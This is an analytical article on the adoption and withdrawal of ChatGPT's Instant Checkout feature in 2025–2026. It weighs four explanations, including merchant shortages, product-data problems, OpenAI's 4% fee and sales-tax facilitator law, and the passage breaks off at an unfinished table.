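# Why ChatGPT's Instant Checkout failed to gain adoption, 2025–2026

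## What Instant Checkout was and how OpenAI withdrew it

Instant Checkout was a ChatGPT feature that let people in the United States buy products without leaving the conversation. OpenAI launched it on 29 September 2025 and withdrew it in March 2026, after few shops had joined and few people had used it to buy anything. It was a high-profile test of agentic commerce, the industry's term for shopping in which an AI system helps people buy products as well as find them.

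Before Instant Checkout, ChatGPT answered shopping questions with suggestions that linked to shops' websites, where the customer paid. In *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*, published in Fortune on launch day, Kahn (2025) compared this to a Google search. A purchase that starts in ChatGPT and finishes on the shop's own site is called a click-out. Instant Checkout removed the trip to the shop's site. More than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week, many of them without paying, and OpenAI could now charge shops a small fee on every completed sale.

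OpenAI developed the technical standard with Stripe, a payments company that also supplied the payment step. ChatGPT users could first buy from Etsy, an online marketplace with more than five million small sellers. Shopify, whose software runs the online stores of millions of independent merchants, was to come next. Walmart joined as a partner two weeks after the launch.

At launch, Instant Checkout was available only to users in the United States on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, who could buy one item at a time from US Etsy sellers. In its launch post, *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI said over a million Shopify merchants, including Glossier, SKIMS, Spanx and Vuori, were "coming soon". It promised to add multi-item carts next, then more merchants and regions, but gave no dates for any of these additions.

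### One purchase, from question to delivery

When a shopper typed a query such as "help me find a ceramic plate set", the example in HomePage News' *Etsy Teams With OpenAI To Enable Direct Purchasing in ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT searched the web for plate sets and showed them, as it had before Instant Checkout. According to OpenAI, nobody could pay for a place in these results, and a product got no preference for supporting Instant Checkout. When several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT also ranked their offers, and this ranking did take into account whether a merchant had Instant Checkout, along with price, availability, quality and whether the merchant was the primary seller. This second ranking would seldom have applied to one-off handmade goods.

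Many Etsy listings in ChatGPT had no "Buy" button. Modern Retail's *How Etsy sellers feel about the new ChatGPT checkout integration* (2025) reports that, in the first week, queries such as "Buy Etsy dog mug" each brought up dozens of Etsy products, but many had only a "visit" button that led to Etsy's website. An Etsy spokesperson said the checkout covered only sellers in Offsite Ads, a programme in which Etsy advertises sellers' goods around the web and takes a fee when an advertisement leads to a sale. Etsy enrols every seller automatically and lets some opt out. It would not tell Modern Retail how many sellers were in the programme, but the spokesperson said shoppers could buy millions of items in ChatGPT.

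If the plates did have the button, tapping it opened a checkout inside the chat. ChatGPT then communicated with the shop through the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), OpenAI and Stripe's open standard for exchanging product, order and payment data. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, a manual for developers, describes the procedure. ChatGPT sent the shop's server a request to start a checkout session, naming the item and the quantity. The server replied with the full state of the cart: the price, any discount, tax, delivery options, the total, and any message for the customer, such as a notice that the item was out of stock.

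Whenever the shopper changed something, such as the address or the delivery speed, ChatGPT sent an update to the shop's server, which returned an updated cart. The server calculated all the amounts, including sales tax, and ChatGPT only displayed them. In OpenAI's worked example, an item costs 300 (presumably cents), tax adds 30 and standard delivery adds 100, for a total of 430. If the shopper switches to express delivery at 500, the server returns a total of 830.

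The shopper then confirmed the order, delivery address and payment method. A ChatGPT subscriber could use the card already on file for the subscription. Other options included a different card, Apple Pay, Google Pay and Link, Stripe's payment service for consumers. OpenAI required the user to approve each step explicitly, so despite the talk of agents, the software mainly found the plates and passed messages. Kahn thought it easy to imagine a later version that would buy on a single instruction without checking back, but OpenAI had not launched one.

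Stripe had built a new way to handle payment. In an ordinary online purchase, the shop or its payment company takes the customer's card details. With Instant Checkout, ChatGPT stood between the customer and the shop, and neither customer nor shop would want card numbers passing through a chatbot. Once the shopper had chosen how to pay, Stripe therefore issued a Shared Payment Token, a credential that lets ChatGPT start a payment without exposing the card details. Each token works for only one merchant and one cart total, so a thief who got hold of it could not spend it at another shop or on a more expensive order.

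Shops that used a different payment company could still take part. They could accept Stripe's token and process the money elsewhere, or their payment company could build an equivalent from the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*, which also makes each such payment single-use. Direct integration under the spec was open only to payment companies and to merchants that kept customers' card data in their own vaults and met the top level of the card industry's security standard. In practice, nearly everyone relied on Stripe at first, because its token was the first implementation and others were still "coming soon".

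ChatGPT sent the token to the shop with a request to complete the checkout. The shop could accept or decline the order. If it accepted, it charged the token through its own payment provider, created the order and sent back an order number, as the Agentic Commerce Protocol documentation requires. After that, ChatGPT only received status updates from the shop. The shop packed and shipped the plates and handled any returns and complaints.

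Etsy sellers saw ChatGPT orders as they would any other sale, according to Simply Business, a British insurance broker that publishes guides for small firms. Buyers, however, checked out as guests. Etsy emailed them a receipt, and they could reply to it to reach the seller. Without an account, though, they cannot leave a review or ask Etsy to step in over a problem, according to Etsy's help pages. One seller, who spoke to Modern Retail anonymously, disliked this because the business depended on reviews.

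OpenAI designed Instant Checkout so that it would not be the merchant of record, the business that is legally the seller and answers for payment, refunds and, normally, tax. It wrote in its launch post that the merchant would hold that role. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Getting started for Sellers* makes the seller responsible for calculating prices, discounts, taxes and shipping, tracking stock, taking payment and fulfilling the order. Each Etsy sale involved two businesses other than OpenAI, the marketplace that took the guest order and the individual seller that shipped the item. OpenAI and Stripe did not distinguish between them in their announcements, although which of the two was the merchant of record matters for sales tax.

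Joining Instant Checkout took more work than enabling agentic payments, which OpenAI said merchants already using Stripe could do "in as little as one line of code". A shop that built its own connection to the checkout also had to handle five kinds of request (to create, update, complete, cancel and look up a session), send ChatGPT updates on each order, and pass a set of conformance tests. Anyone could build with ACP, but selling through Instant Checkout required OpenAI's approval.

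The one-item limit seems to have been a choice OpenAI made for ChatGPT rather than a restriction in the standard. OpenAI's specification has ChatGPT send a list of items, each with its own quantity, so it allows a cart of several products.

### From the Etsy launch to the March withdrawal

Etsy's integration went live on launch day. In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Rafe Colburn, Etsy's chief product and technology officer, presented the partnership as a way to remove barriers for shoppers. A week later, three Etsy sellers told a Modern Retail reporter that they had not heard of the integration until the reporter contacted them.

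On 14 October, Walmart (2025) announced that its customers and members of its warehouse chain, Sam's Club, would "soon" be able to buy through ChatGPT using Instant Checkout, whether they were planning meals, restocking household essentials or looking for something new. Doug McMillon, then chief executive, predicted that online shopping would no longer mean a search bar and a long list of results. Planning a week's meals produces a basket of groceries, but the checkout OpenAI had just launched took one item at a time. Sales of Walmart products through the feature began in November.

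As late as 25 February 2026, the industry still seemed to be moving toward checkouts inside chatbots. The Information, a technology news site, wrote that day that AI companies had mostly stopped trying to build agents that shop on retailers' websites and had turned to chatbot checkouts instead. OpenAI had itself tried the browsing approach with its Operator agent, whose first partner brands in January 2025 included Etsy, Instacart and eBay.

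Some of the first signs of the change came from OpenAI's partners a week later. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told a Morgan Stanley investor conference in San Francisco on 3 March that only around a dozen of Shopify's merchants were selling through AI tools. On 4 March, Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge of its AI products, told the same conference that Instant Checkout was "a very temporary moment in time" and that people would no longer see it in a month. That quotation comes from Claw Times, a minor site that relies on CNBC's reporting, so it deserves some caution.

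That same day, Ann Gehan and Sri Muppidi of The Information were the first to report that OpenAI was scaling back its plan for shopping directly inside ChatGPT. An OpenAI spokesperson told them that checkouts would now take place in apps that plug into ChatGPT instead of in the product listings in its search results. The spokesperson confirmed the change to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), which published the statement on 6 March.

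OpenAI's change of plan became public on 4 March, but the withdrawal itself seems to have taken place over the course of the month. The research firm Forrester, in *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* (2026), gives 4 March as the day OpenAI "quietly removed" the feature for Shopify merchants and other retailers. If Danker's remark is accurate, however, Walmart's version was still running then and had some weeks left.

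OpenAI did not publish its own account until 24 March, nearly three weeks after the report. That account, *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), is mostly about improvements to browsing: visual results, side-by-side comparisons of price and features, and searches that start from an uploaded picture. In one sentence well down the page, OpenAI wrote that merchants would use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products, which meant the end of Instant Checkout.

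### What ended and what carried on

OpenAI gave up purchases from product listings, in which users clicked a "Buy" button beside a search result, then ordered and paid in the chat. It continued to work on shopping, and after March it focused more than before on product discovery, meaning finding and comparing products before a purchase. The same post announced that the new browsing features would reach all Free, Go, Plus and Pro users within the week.

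ACP also continued, but its main use was no longer orders and payments, as it had been under Instant Checkout. In March OpenAI extended it to carry details of promotions and product feeds, the data connections through which a shop sends its prices, stock and descriptions to another service. Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair had already connected for this purpose, more large retailers than had ever been announced for Instant Checkout. The standard still covers ordering. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, the company's current documentation, describes how to create and complete a checkout session, and it now credits Meta as a creator of ACP alongside Stripe and OpenAI.

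Instant Checkout's official successor was the ChatGPT app, a company's own interface running inside ChatGPT. Such apps existed before OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout. Target had announced one in time for the 2025 holiday season, and The Knot, DoorDash and Instacart had also announced apps. Walmart's app launched on 24 March, at first only in web browsers, and let customers link their Walmart accounts, use the loyalty scheme and pay through Walmart's own system. According to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026), Sephora was also launching an app but planned to add checkout later.

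For many shops, the change was closer to a return to the click-out, although OpenAI's spokesperson had described Instant Checkout as "moving to Apps". CNBC reported in March, according to Retail Insight Network's summary, that shoppers would go to the retailer's own website to pay. Shopify merchants are the clearest case. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* reports that Shopify told the firm on 6 March it was still supplying its merchants' listings to ChatGPT, but the checkout in the chat had gone. A shopper who picks a Shopify product now pays on the merchant's own store, which opens in a browser window within ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's help page *Shopping from Shopify merchants in ChatGPT*, which was current in September 2026.

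The apps that were to replace Instant Checkout were not thriving either. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) counted more than 300 of them at the end of March, covering far more than retail. Drawing on interviews with app makers, it reported that the apps had started slowly, were hard to find, and lacked functions that partner companies had held back. The apps were therefore still unproven when OpenAI chose them over Instant Checkout, so their appeal explains little of the decision.

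### Four explanations

The Information called the reasons for the change "unclear", though people retelling its story often omit this. Its reporters mentioned the small number of merchants and one unnamed person's remark about how users behaved, but presented neither as the cause. Four explanations have since become common.

The simplest explanation is that there was too little to buy. Hardly any shops beyond Etsy and Walmart connected, and the expected million Shopify merchants did not join.

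Another explanation is that OpenAI had not yet set up systems to collect and remit US state sales taxes. This was reported in February 2026, and *OpenAI scales back its integrated commerce plans* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, linked it to the withdrawal. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the checkout's design, in which the merchant was supposed to calculate and remit the tax.

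A person familiar with the project told The Information that OpenAI's staff had come to realise that shoppers were using ChatGPT to research products but paying elsewhere. Danker later gave WIRED figures that are consistent with this, with Walmart purchases inside ChatGPT converting at a much lower rate than click-outs to Walmart's website.

OpenAI's explanation in its 24 March post was that the first version of Instant Checkout lacked the flexibility the company wanted to offer merchants.

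## The explanation that hardly any shops could sell through it

Five months after OpenAI and Stripe promised that more than a million Shopify merchants would join Instant Checkout, probably between a dozen and 30 had joined.

The shortage of shops on Instant Checkout is well established, but its cause is not. OpenAI and its partners may have been unable to connect shops fast enough, in which case Instant Checkout ended before most merchants had a chance to try it. Alternatively, merchants may have been able to join but decided against it.

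### Where the figure of a dozen comes from

The best-known count of shops selling through Instant Checkout is a dozen, which Finkelstein gave at the Morgan Stanley conference on 3 March. He was counting only Shopify merchants, so the figure leaves out Walmart and Etsy's sellers.

The remark probably does not refer to ChatGPT alone, either. Most accounts of it are broader, although Forrester took it to mean merchants that were live in ChatGPT. According to Retail Systems, the dozen were selling through AI tools including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Quartr's *Shopify (SHOP) Morgan Stanley Technology, Media & Telecom Conference 2026 summary* (2026), a digest for investors, also describes the dozen as the early users of Shopify's tools for listing products on all three. On this reading, ChatGPT had at most a dozen merchants, and fewer if some of them sold only through Gemini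 or Copilot.

Forrester also reports a higher figure from Shopify, which had told the firm about a month earlier, so around the start of February, that the number was "closer to 30 and climbing". This is hard to reconcile with Finkelstein's dozen, because a rising number should not have fallen by more than half by March, especially if his count covered more chatbots. He may have been speaking loosely or counting only merchants that were actively selling, or some shops may have dropped out. Forrester gives both numbers without explaining the difference. The evidence supports saying that Shopify's president put the number at about a dozen in early March, but it doesn't establish that only a dozen Shopify merchants ever joined.

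In another much-quoted statistic, Finkelstein has said that orders reaching Shopify merchants from AI chats grew 15-fold from January 2025. Instant Checkout did not exist then, so the figure must include shoppers who followed a link and paid on the shop's own site. In *Shopify opened the AI shopping floodgates. So far, not much has happened* (Sagan, 2026), the Morningstar analyst Dan Romanoff says the starting point was effectively zero, so almost any growth would look impressive.

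### The forecast of thousands more

Shopify did not present the dozen as a sign of failure. TechRound, which quotes the session at the greatest length, reports that Finkelstein predicted thousands more merchants would be live on AI applications "in the next couple of weeks", and millions within a year or two.

Reuters' *Shopify President Says Agentic Commerce Has The Opportunity*, a brief sent out the same day, and Newsquawk's *Shopify (SHOP) CFO says thousands more merchants will be live* (2026) both attributed the first part of that forecast to Shopify's chief financial officer. Finkelstein is more likely to have said it. In TechRound's quotation, the forecast comes straight after a remark about waiting for AI applications to open their doors, and Sagan separately attributes that remark to him. The two headlines are also worded almost identically, so they may well reflect one mistake rather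 than two independent reports.

The forecast held up well on numbers. Sagan reports that Shopify opened AI shopping to millions of its merchants in the last week of March. But OpenAI had given up Instant Checkout by then, and customers of the newly added merchants paid on the merchants' own sites.

The timing makes it less clear that OpenAI withdrew the checkout because it had too few shops. The Information reported the change of plan the day after Finkelstein spoke. If thousands of merchants were weeks from joining, OpenAI stopped just as the shortage was about to ease. It may have doubted the forecast or already decided not to let those merchants into the checkout. Landymore suggests in *OpenAI's Pivot Into Shopping Has Been a Disaster* that the shortage was partly a result of low sales, because so few users were completing purchases that OpenAI had little incentive to do the hard work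 of running a storefront. This is Landymore's inference, but it fits the dates.

### Evidence that shops could not get in

Finkelstein told the conference that the "only reason" access was restricted was that Shopify was waiting for the AI companies to open up. He had an interest in blaming them, since he was explaining a very small number to investors and the alternative was to blame Shopify.

Other reporting supports this explanation, though. OpenAI had to add each retailer to the checkout individually, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users research products but won't buy there*, which relies on The Information. A company working that way can sign up a few famous brands but not a million small shops. Shopify's early testers fit this pattern. A spokesperson told Sagan that Glossier and Skims were among the first to test Shopify's AI selling tools, in November. OpenAI had named both brands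 in its launch post.

At least one large merchant tried to join and was left waiting, though this is a single anonymous case. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's retail push highlights AI's data integration hurdle*, also drawing on The Information, describes a Shopify merchant with about $300 million in annual sales that applied to the test version of the checkout. When its chief executive asked Shopify what was happening, Shopify said the rollout was going slowly. Goldman (2025), in *How OpenAI and Stripe's latest move could blow up online shopping*, also quotes Michelle Fradin, a product lead for ChatGPT, saying that merchant demand was strong from the start, although a company launching a product would be expected to say so.

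A launch planned for 26 January seems to have had little effect. InternetRetailing's *Shopify merchants face 4% OpenAI fee on ChatGPT sales, reports The Information* (2026) relays a LinkedIn post by The Information's Ann Gehan saying that most Shopify merchants would be able to start selling directly through ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Google's AI Mode that day. Five weeks later, Finkelstein was still speaking of a dozen merchants.

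The missed date also suggests that OpenAI's slow onboarding was not the only obstacle. If Finkelstein's dozen covered all the chatbots, then few merchants were getting into Google's and Microsoft's checkouts either, which OpenAI did not control. In that case, either several AI companies were slow at once or Shopify caused some of the delay. Four days before the planned start, Finkelstein said in a Modern Retail interview, *Shopify President Harley Finkelstein on why AI shopping 'can't just scrape information'* (2026), that selling through AI might seem to be taking a long time partly because commerce is complicated and Shopify was trying to build the right infrastructure first.

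### Why product data held up the checkout

The most specific explanation for the delay is trouble with product data. In January 2026, The Information reported that this was why in-chat checkouts were not yet widely available. Two people with knowledge of the work said that OpenAI, Shopify and Stripe were looking for better ways to standardise and share merchants' product information. The report is somewhat credible because it came out well before the withdrawal, when no one yet had to justify it.

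A shopping search still works when its data is slightly out of date. If ChatGPT lists a pair of shoes at $80 and the shop has since raised the price to $85, a shopper who follows the link sees the new price on the shop's page before deciding. With a "Buy" button in the chat, the shopper decides based on what ChatGPT displays, so the details have to be right for the exact item, at that moment, for delivery to that address.

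OpenAI's *Product Feed Spec*, the original instructions for sending product data to ChatGPT, shows how much detail this involves. One of its examples is a men's trail running shoe in blue, US size 10. A shop might have a single web page for that shoe, but if it comes in four colours and ten sizes, there are 40 versions, and any of them can sell out separately. OpenAI's fuller documentation, *Agentic Commerce*, therefore tells merchants to give each version its own identifier, and its own price and availability where these differ. The feed also lists shipping charges by place and type of service, such as $16 for overnight delivery to California, and each delivery option in the cart needs its earliest and latest arrival dates.

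With Instant Checkout, the shop's server could still correct bad data in the cart, and OpenAI made merchants test the out-of-stock message before they went live, so an error in the feed would seldom have led to a wrong charge. But the server checked the cart only after the shopper had tapped "Buy". If the feed was wrong, a customer who was ready to pay would have learned only then that the shoe was unavailable or cost more than ChatGPT had shown.

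Reading the information off shops' websites, known as scraping, is a poor substitute for a feed. A program that visits the shoe's page can usually find the name, the picture and a price. It may not detect that the blue size 10 sold out that morning, because many shops show this only when a customer selects the colour and size. It often cannot find the delivery charge either, because that depends on the address. The information it collects also starts to go out of date immediately. OpenAI addressed this by accepting feed updates every 15 minutes, which works only if a shop has accurate figures to send that often.

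Many shops do not keep their product information in one place. EMARKETER points out that a merchant may have separate systems for stock, prices and delivery, which were not designed to answer a chatbot's questions. One system may list an item as in stock when another has it on back order (customers can order it, but the shop is still waiting for supplies). Forrester also found that the feeds generally showed what was for sale on the shop's website, and that merchants had not set aside stock for ChatGPT or chosen which products to sell there. As a result, sold-out items appeared, along with exclusive products that the shop had never meant to offer through a chatbot.

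In the Modern Retail interview, Finkelstein complained that scraping misses the bundles, discounts, delivery choices and loyalty schemes that a shop uses to sell. Marketing Brew's *Shopify is pushing forward with agents and AI* (2026) reports that he later said visitors from AI searches using Shopify's own product catalogue were twice as likely to buy as visitors from AI searches in general, where the information was often scraped or outdated. Shopify sells access to that catalogue, and products in it may differ from the rest in other ways, so the figure does not isolate the effect of better data.

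Some evidence suggests that the problem reached Instant Checkout's users. CNBC reported in March that the feature did not always show real-time information on items, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Google Refine Early AI Commerce Strategies*. Nobody has published how often this happened or how many sales it prevented.

Outside specialists mostly thought the data problem was real and would take a long time to fix. Leigh McKenzie of the marketing software company Semrush, quoted in Search Engine Land's *OpenAI's big ChatGPT Instant Checkout plan just changed*, called standardising tens of millions of live product records a decade-scale problem that Google had already solved with its Merchant Center. Jarboe (2026), in *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part*, reports that the testing company QAwerk still found product data, checkouts and refunds unready for AI agents in September,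 after Instant Checkout had ended.

Still, Shopify's merchants should have been among the easier ones to connect. They all use the same software, and Shopify was already gathering their products into a single catalogue. Etsy, which also keeps its sellers' listings in one system, went live on the first day. Messy data convincingly explains why OpenAI could not quickly connect a million unrelated shops. It is a weaker explanation for why at most a few dozen Shopify merchants went live, unless the larger ones kept their real stock figures outside Shopify or the shared catalogue was not ready.

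### Whether the 4% fee kept shops away

The other explanation for the shortage is that merchants did not want to join, and the reason usually given is the fee. At launch, OpenAI mentioned only a "small fee". In January, a Shopify spokesperson told The Information that Shopify merchants would pay OpenAI 4% of each sale made through the ChatGPT checkout, on top of Shopify's own charges. Google and Microsoft were charging nothing extra for the time being, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*.

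On a $50 order, the merchant pays OpenAI a $2 fee and also pays for card processing. Chris Jones, who runs the payments consultancy PSE Consulting, told Constantinescu (2026) that Shopify's US rates can easily reach 3% to 5% in practice, which would be $1.50 to $2.50. The two charges total $3.50 to $4.50, or 7% to 9% of the order, before product and postage costs. On the same order through Gemini, Copilot or the shop's own website, the merchant would pay only the card processing charge. If a shop normally makes a $5 profit on a $50 sale, OpenAI's fee would take 40% of that profit.

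That $2 is cheap if ChatGPT brings a shop a customer it would never have reached, but less so if the customer would have come anyway. Jones thought merchants would instinctively compare the 4% with card charges and find it high, but argued that they should ask what kind of buyer they were paying for. Shopifreaks' *Shopify confirms a 4% fee on sales made through ChatGPT* similarly notes that merchants often pay much more than 4% to be discovered on other platforms.

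The trouble with this defence is that merchants could be discovered without paying. PYMNTS reports that a shop which stayed out of the checkout would still appear in ChatGPT's answers, with a link to its own website. The $2 therefore bought only the convenience of paying in the chat. It was worth spending only on shoppers who would otherwise have given up on the way to the shop's site, and merchants had no easy way to tell in advance whether these outnumbered the shoppers who would have followed the link and bought anyway.

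Shops therefore had a sensible reason to refuse, but there is no evidence that many did. Goldman suggested at launch that fees might put off sellers with thin margins, and that some brands would not want to give up control of their relationship with customers, but this was a prediction. InternetRetailing describes mixed reactions to the 4% fee. None of the coverage identifies a shop that turned down the chance to join because of the fee.

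The timing also counts against the fee as an explanation. The rate became public nearly four months after launch, when the Shopify rollout was already late. AI CERTs' *ChatGPT Shopify Sales*, a training company's blog post and a weak source, says that Shopify's documentation promised a 30-day free trial. If that is right, a merchant that joined at the end of January would have paid OpenAI nothing until about the beginning of March.

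Google's and Microsoft's checkouts, which had no extra fee, offer a rough comparison. Shopify planned to put merchants' products on sale automatically where there was no such fee and to make merchants opt in where there was one, as with ChatGPT. If the fee had been the main obstacle, Gemini and Copilot should have gained many Shopify merchants from late January while ChatGPT had hardly any. But Finkelstein's figure in March, which seems to have included all three, was about a dozen merchants. The free checkouts had hardly any merchants either, so something other than the fee must have been holding them back.

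The 4% fee might have mattered more if the rollout had gone ahead. Many small merchants never change their default settings, and ChatGPT was the one option they would have had to switch on. But OpenAI dropped the fee along with the checkout, as Sagan reported on 1 April, so it never found out how many of the million merchants would have agreed to pay it.

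## The explanation that OpenAI was not ready to collect sales tax

The sales-tax explanation comes from a single report, published about three weeks before OpenAI changed its plans. In February 2026, The Information wrote that people working on commerce inside OpenAI still hadn't decided how to handle state sales taxes on purchases made through ChatGPT. The report relied on second-hand accounts from two people who had talked with those staff, and it did not say that anything had broken down.

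Later accounts described the problem in stronger terms. By March, The Decoder was reporting, citing The Information, that OpenAI "still hadn't built systems" to collect and remit the tax. *OpenAI Just Blinked*, a blog post by the online shop software company Spree Commerce, said OpenAI "couldn't even handle sales tax". The Decoder's wording is consistent with the original report, since a company that hasn't decided how to collect a tax probably hasn't built the systems to do it. Nothing in the reporting supports Spree Commerce's claim that OpenAI tried and failed.

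ACP left sales tax to the merchant, so it is not obvious why OpenAI had anything to decide. When Instant Checkout launched, Stripe said that merchants would "calculate and remit" the tax as they normally did. *Agentic commerce in production*, OpenAI's guide for developers, explains that the merchant's name appears on the customer's card statement.

The arrangement seems to have worked for the sales that took place. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI is having trouble with e-commerce basics like sales tax* (2026), which quotes more of The Information's report, says that Etsy and Shopify handled the transactions, including the tax. That oversimplifies Shopify's role. Craftybase, which sells bookkeeping software to small makers, explains that Etsy collects and remits sales tax for its sellers, but merchants with their own Shopify stores have to do this themselves.

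The Information was mostly concerned about what would happen if Instant Checkout grew. In the passage Shopifreaks quotes, Gehan wrote that ChatGPT would probably need to list more goods, including big brands, which could force OpenAI to process more of each transaction itself. OpenAI might then need compliance staff and its own system for collecting and remitting tax, and a large shopping business could attract state audits. This is a concern because state law can make a platform responsible for the tax on other companies' sales, whatever its contracts say.

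### How a platform comes to owe the tax

Until 2018, a state could make a business collect its sales tax only if the business had a physical presence there, such as a shop or a warehouse. South Dakota challenged this rule with a law aimed at online retailers. According to the Supreme Court's *South Dakota v. Wayfair* opinion, the law required out-of-state sellers to collect the tax "as if the seller had a physical presence in the state". It applied only to sellers that delivered more than $100,000 of goods or services into South Dakota in a year, or made at least 200 separate sales there.

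South Dakota sued three online retailers, Wayfair, Overstock.com and Newegg. The retailers won in the state's courts because of earlier Supreme Court decisions. The Supreme Court then overruled those decisions and held that a state can require a seller to collect sales tax even if the seller has no physical presence there, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *Supreme Court Decides South Dakota v. Wayfair, Inc*.

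South Dakota's law covered sellers. After the ruling, states also passed laws requiring marketplace facilitators to collect sales tax. These are platforms that list other businesses' goods and handle the payment. Commenda, a tax-compliance company, counts such laws in Washington, D.C., and all 45 states with a statewide sales tax. A state can collect from one large platform much more easily than from thousands of small sellers.

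The laws vary, but nearly all share two elements, according to *Artificial Intelligence Goes Shopping, Creates Tax Challenges* (Bloomberg Government, 24 February 2026) by Aleksandra Bal, who leads work on global tax technology at Stripe. The platform must provide a physical or electronic place where sellers list or offer goods. It must also directly or indirectly process or collect the buyer's payment and pass it to the seller.

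A platform that meets both tests has to collect tax in each state where its sales pass a threshold, often $100,000 or 200 transactions a year. Stripe's *Marketplace facilitator laws*, a guide for platforms, says this holds even if a seller would not have reached the threshold alone.

Leaving the tax to merchants can fail when the platform has to collect it but the merchant does not. Suppose a potter in Ohio sells a $50 bowl to someone in Texas through the potter's own website. If the potter sells very little in Texas, the potter doesn't have to collect Texas tax. If the same sale goes through a marketplace facilitator that has passed the Texas threshold, the facilitator has to collect the tax, which is $4 at a rate of 8%. A checkout that relies on the potter's server to calculate the tax would charge no tax, and the platform could owe the state the $4.

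Etsy is a marketplace that collects sales tax for its sellers, so they did not create this problem. Walmart has stores across the country and already collects the tax. The risk was greatest with the million Shopify merchants OpenAI had promised to add, many of them small businesses with customers in states where they were not registered for sales tax.

### Whether Instant Checkout met the two tests

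ChatGPT probably met the listing test, because it showed products from several sellers and let people buy them without leaving the conversation. In Bal's view, an AI agent that does this "effectively provides a marketplace environment", even if it looks nothing like an ordinary online shop. OpenAI had approved the merchants whose products had a "Buy" button, and they paid it a fee on each sale. That looks more like a marketplace than a search engine, although OpenAI could have argued that it was only showing search results from around the web.

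OpenAI had a better argument on payment. Stripe's guide describes a facilitator as a business that collects the payment and remits the funds to the seller. OpenAI did neither, because the merchant charged the customer through its own payment provider. Shopifreaks was right that OpenAI took a cut but wrong that it processed the payments, the two reasons it gave for calling ChatGPT a marketplace "by any definition of the word."

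But many states' laws also cover platforms that handle payment indirectly, and the case against OpenAI rests on these laws. Bal writes that a platform using an outside payment company may still count as a facilitator if it has a contractual role in the transaction. Tax authorities would look at whether it authorised the payment, transmitted the order or otherwise played a central role in the sale. ChatGPT sent the order to the shop and started the payment. Bal concludes that an app with its own checkout and a role in payment is likely to be a marketplace facilitator in many states. But the article doesn't name ChatGPT, and its clearest example is an app that receives the customer's money and passes it on, so it doesn't settle whether Instant Checkout made OpenAI a facilitator.

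Bal's employer, Stripe, sells tax software to platforms, so it benefits if more of them have to collect tax. But Stripe also helped build Instant Checkout and had publicly said that merchants would remit the tax. Bal's conclusion is somewhat more credible because it is awkward for the company.

Pinkham (2025), an executive at TaxCloud, which sells tax software to merchants, took the opposite view in *Agentic commerce is expanding ecommerce*, telling merchants that each sale through ChatGPT was "still your sale: your customer, your revenue, your responsibility". Pinkham warned that a few orders from new states could push a shop over a sales-tax threshold without its noticing. TaxCloud has a commercial interest in this reading, just as Stripe has in Bal's. Pinkham also doesn't address marketplace facilitator laws, which are the main reason to doubt that the merchant alone was responsible.

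OpenAI's terms of service supported Pinkham's position. According to Shopifreaks, under those terms merchants were the ones facilitating the transactions and were responsible for their sales through ChatGPT. In its launch post, OpenAI similarly described ChatGPT as the user's agent, passing information between customer and shop like a personal shopper. Such terms can settle whether OpenAI or a merchant bears a cost, but they do not bind a state tax department. Bal makes a similar point about apps described as personal assistants, saying that the authorities will look at what the app does.

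Shopify had already dealt with a similar question over its Shop app, where people can search for and buy products from many merchants. TaxJar's *Important tax changes for Shopify sellers using the Shop app* reports that since 1 January 2025 the app has collected and remitted tax on all its US orders in states with a sales tax. It does not do this for orders placed on a merchant's own Shopify store, even when the customer pays with Shop Pay, which the app also uses. Numeral's *Is Shopify a Marketplace Facilitator?* attributes the difference to the app's more active role, since it brings buyers to many sellers, promotes their goods and takes part in the payment.

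ChatGPT's shopping results resembled Shopify's Shop app much more than a single merchant's store. The comparison is weaker on payment, because Shop Pay belongs to Shopify and the ChatGPT checkout used Stripe's tokens. Even so, Shopify, one of OpenAI's main partners, had accepted the duty to collect tax for the Shop app nine months before Instant Checkout launched.

OpenAI was also planning to take a larger part in payments. Tech Brew's *Is OpenAI entering its e-commerce era?*, summarising The Information's February report, says OpenAI was working with another software vendor to store customers' card details on servers not tied to any one payment company, and planned to unveil the arrangement by the end of March. Storing card details independently of Stripe would have made it harder for OpenAI to argue that it had no part in the payment.

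No state appears to have ruled on Instant Checkout before it closed. The Sales Tax Institute's *Will Your AI Shopping Agent Catch Your Sales Tax Holiday Discount?* still treats how collection rules apply to AI agents as a question businesses need to work out. OpenAI's staff may have been undecided in February because the law was unclear. Bal's article suggests that a careful adviser would have told them to prepare to collect sales tax.

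Waiting for certainty was also risky, as the ticket-resale site StubHub found in Wisconsin. The Multistate Tax Commission's *Nexus Litigation Update* (2026) reports that the state billed StubHub for $8.6 million in sales tax it had not collected between 2009 and 2013, plus $8.6 million in interest and penalties. StubHub argued that it was not a seller until Wisconsin passed its marketplace law in 2019. The state's Court of Appeals upheld the whole bill, including penalties that a lower tribunal had dismissed. OpenAI's position was weaker in one respect, because the marketplace laws were already in force when it launched Instant Checkout.

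### What the duty would have cost

OpenAI could earn less from a sale than the sales tax due on it. At $50 an order, 2,000 orders would reach a $100,000 threshold. OpenAI would earn $4,000 from those orders at the 4% fee it set for Shopify merchants. If the local tax rate were 8%, the tax on the same orders would be $8,000.

Many states would have required OpenAI to start collecting much earlier, because they also count transactions. The thresholds below come from Stripe's guide and, for Arizona and Alabama, from Commenda's list. The other columns assume $50 orders and a 4% fee.

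| Annual threshold | Orders needed | Value of sales | OpenAI's fees |
|---|---|---|---|
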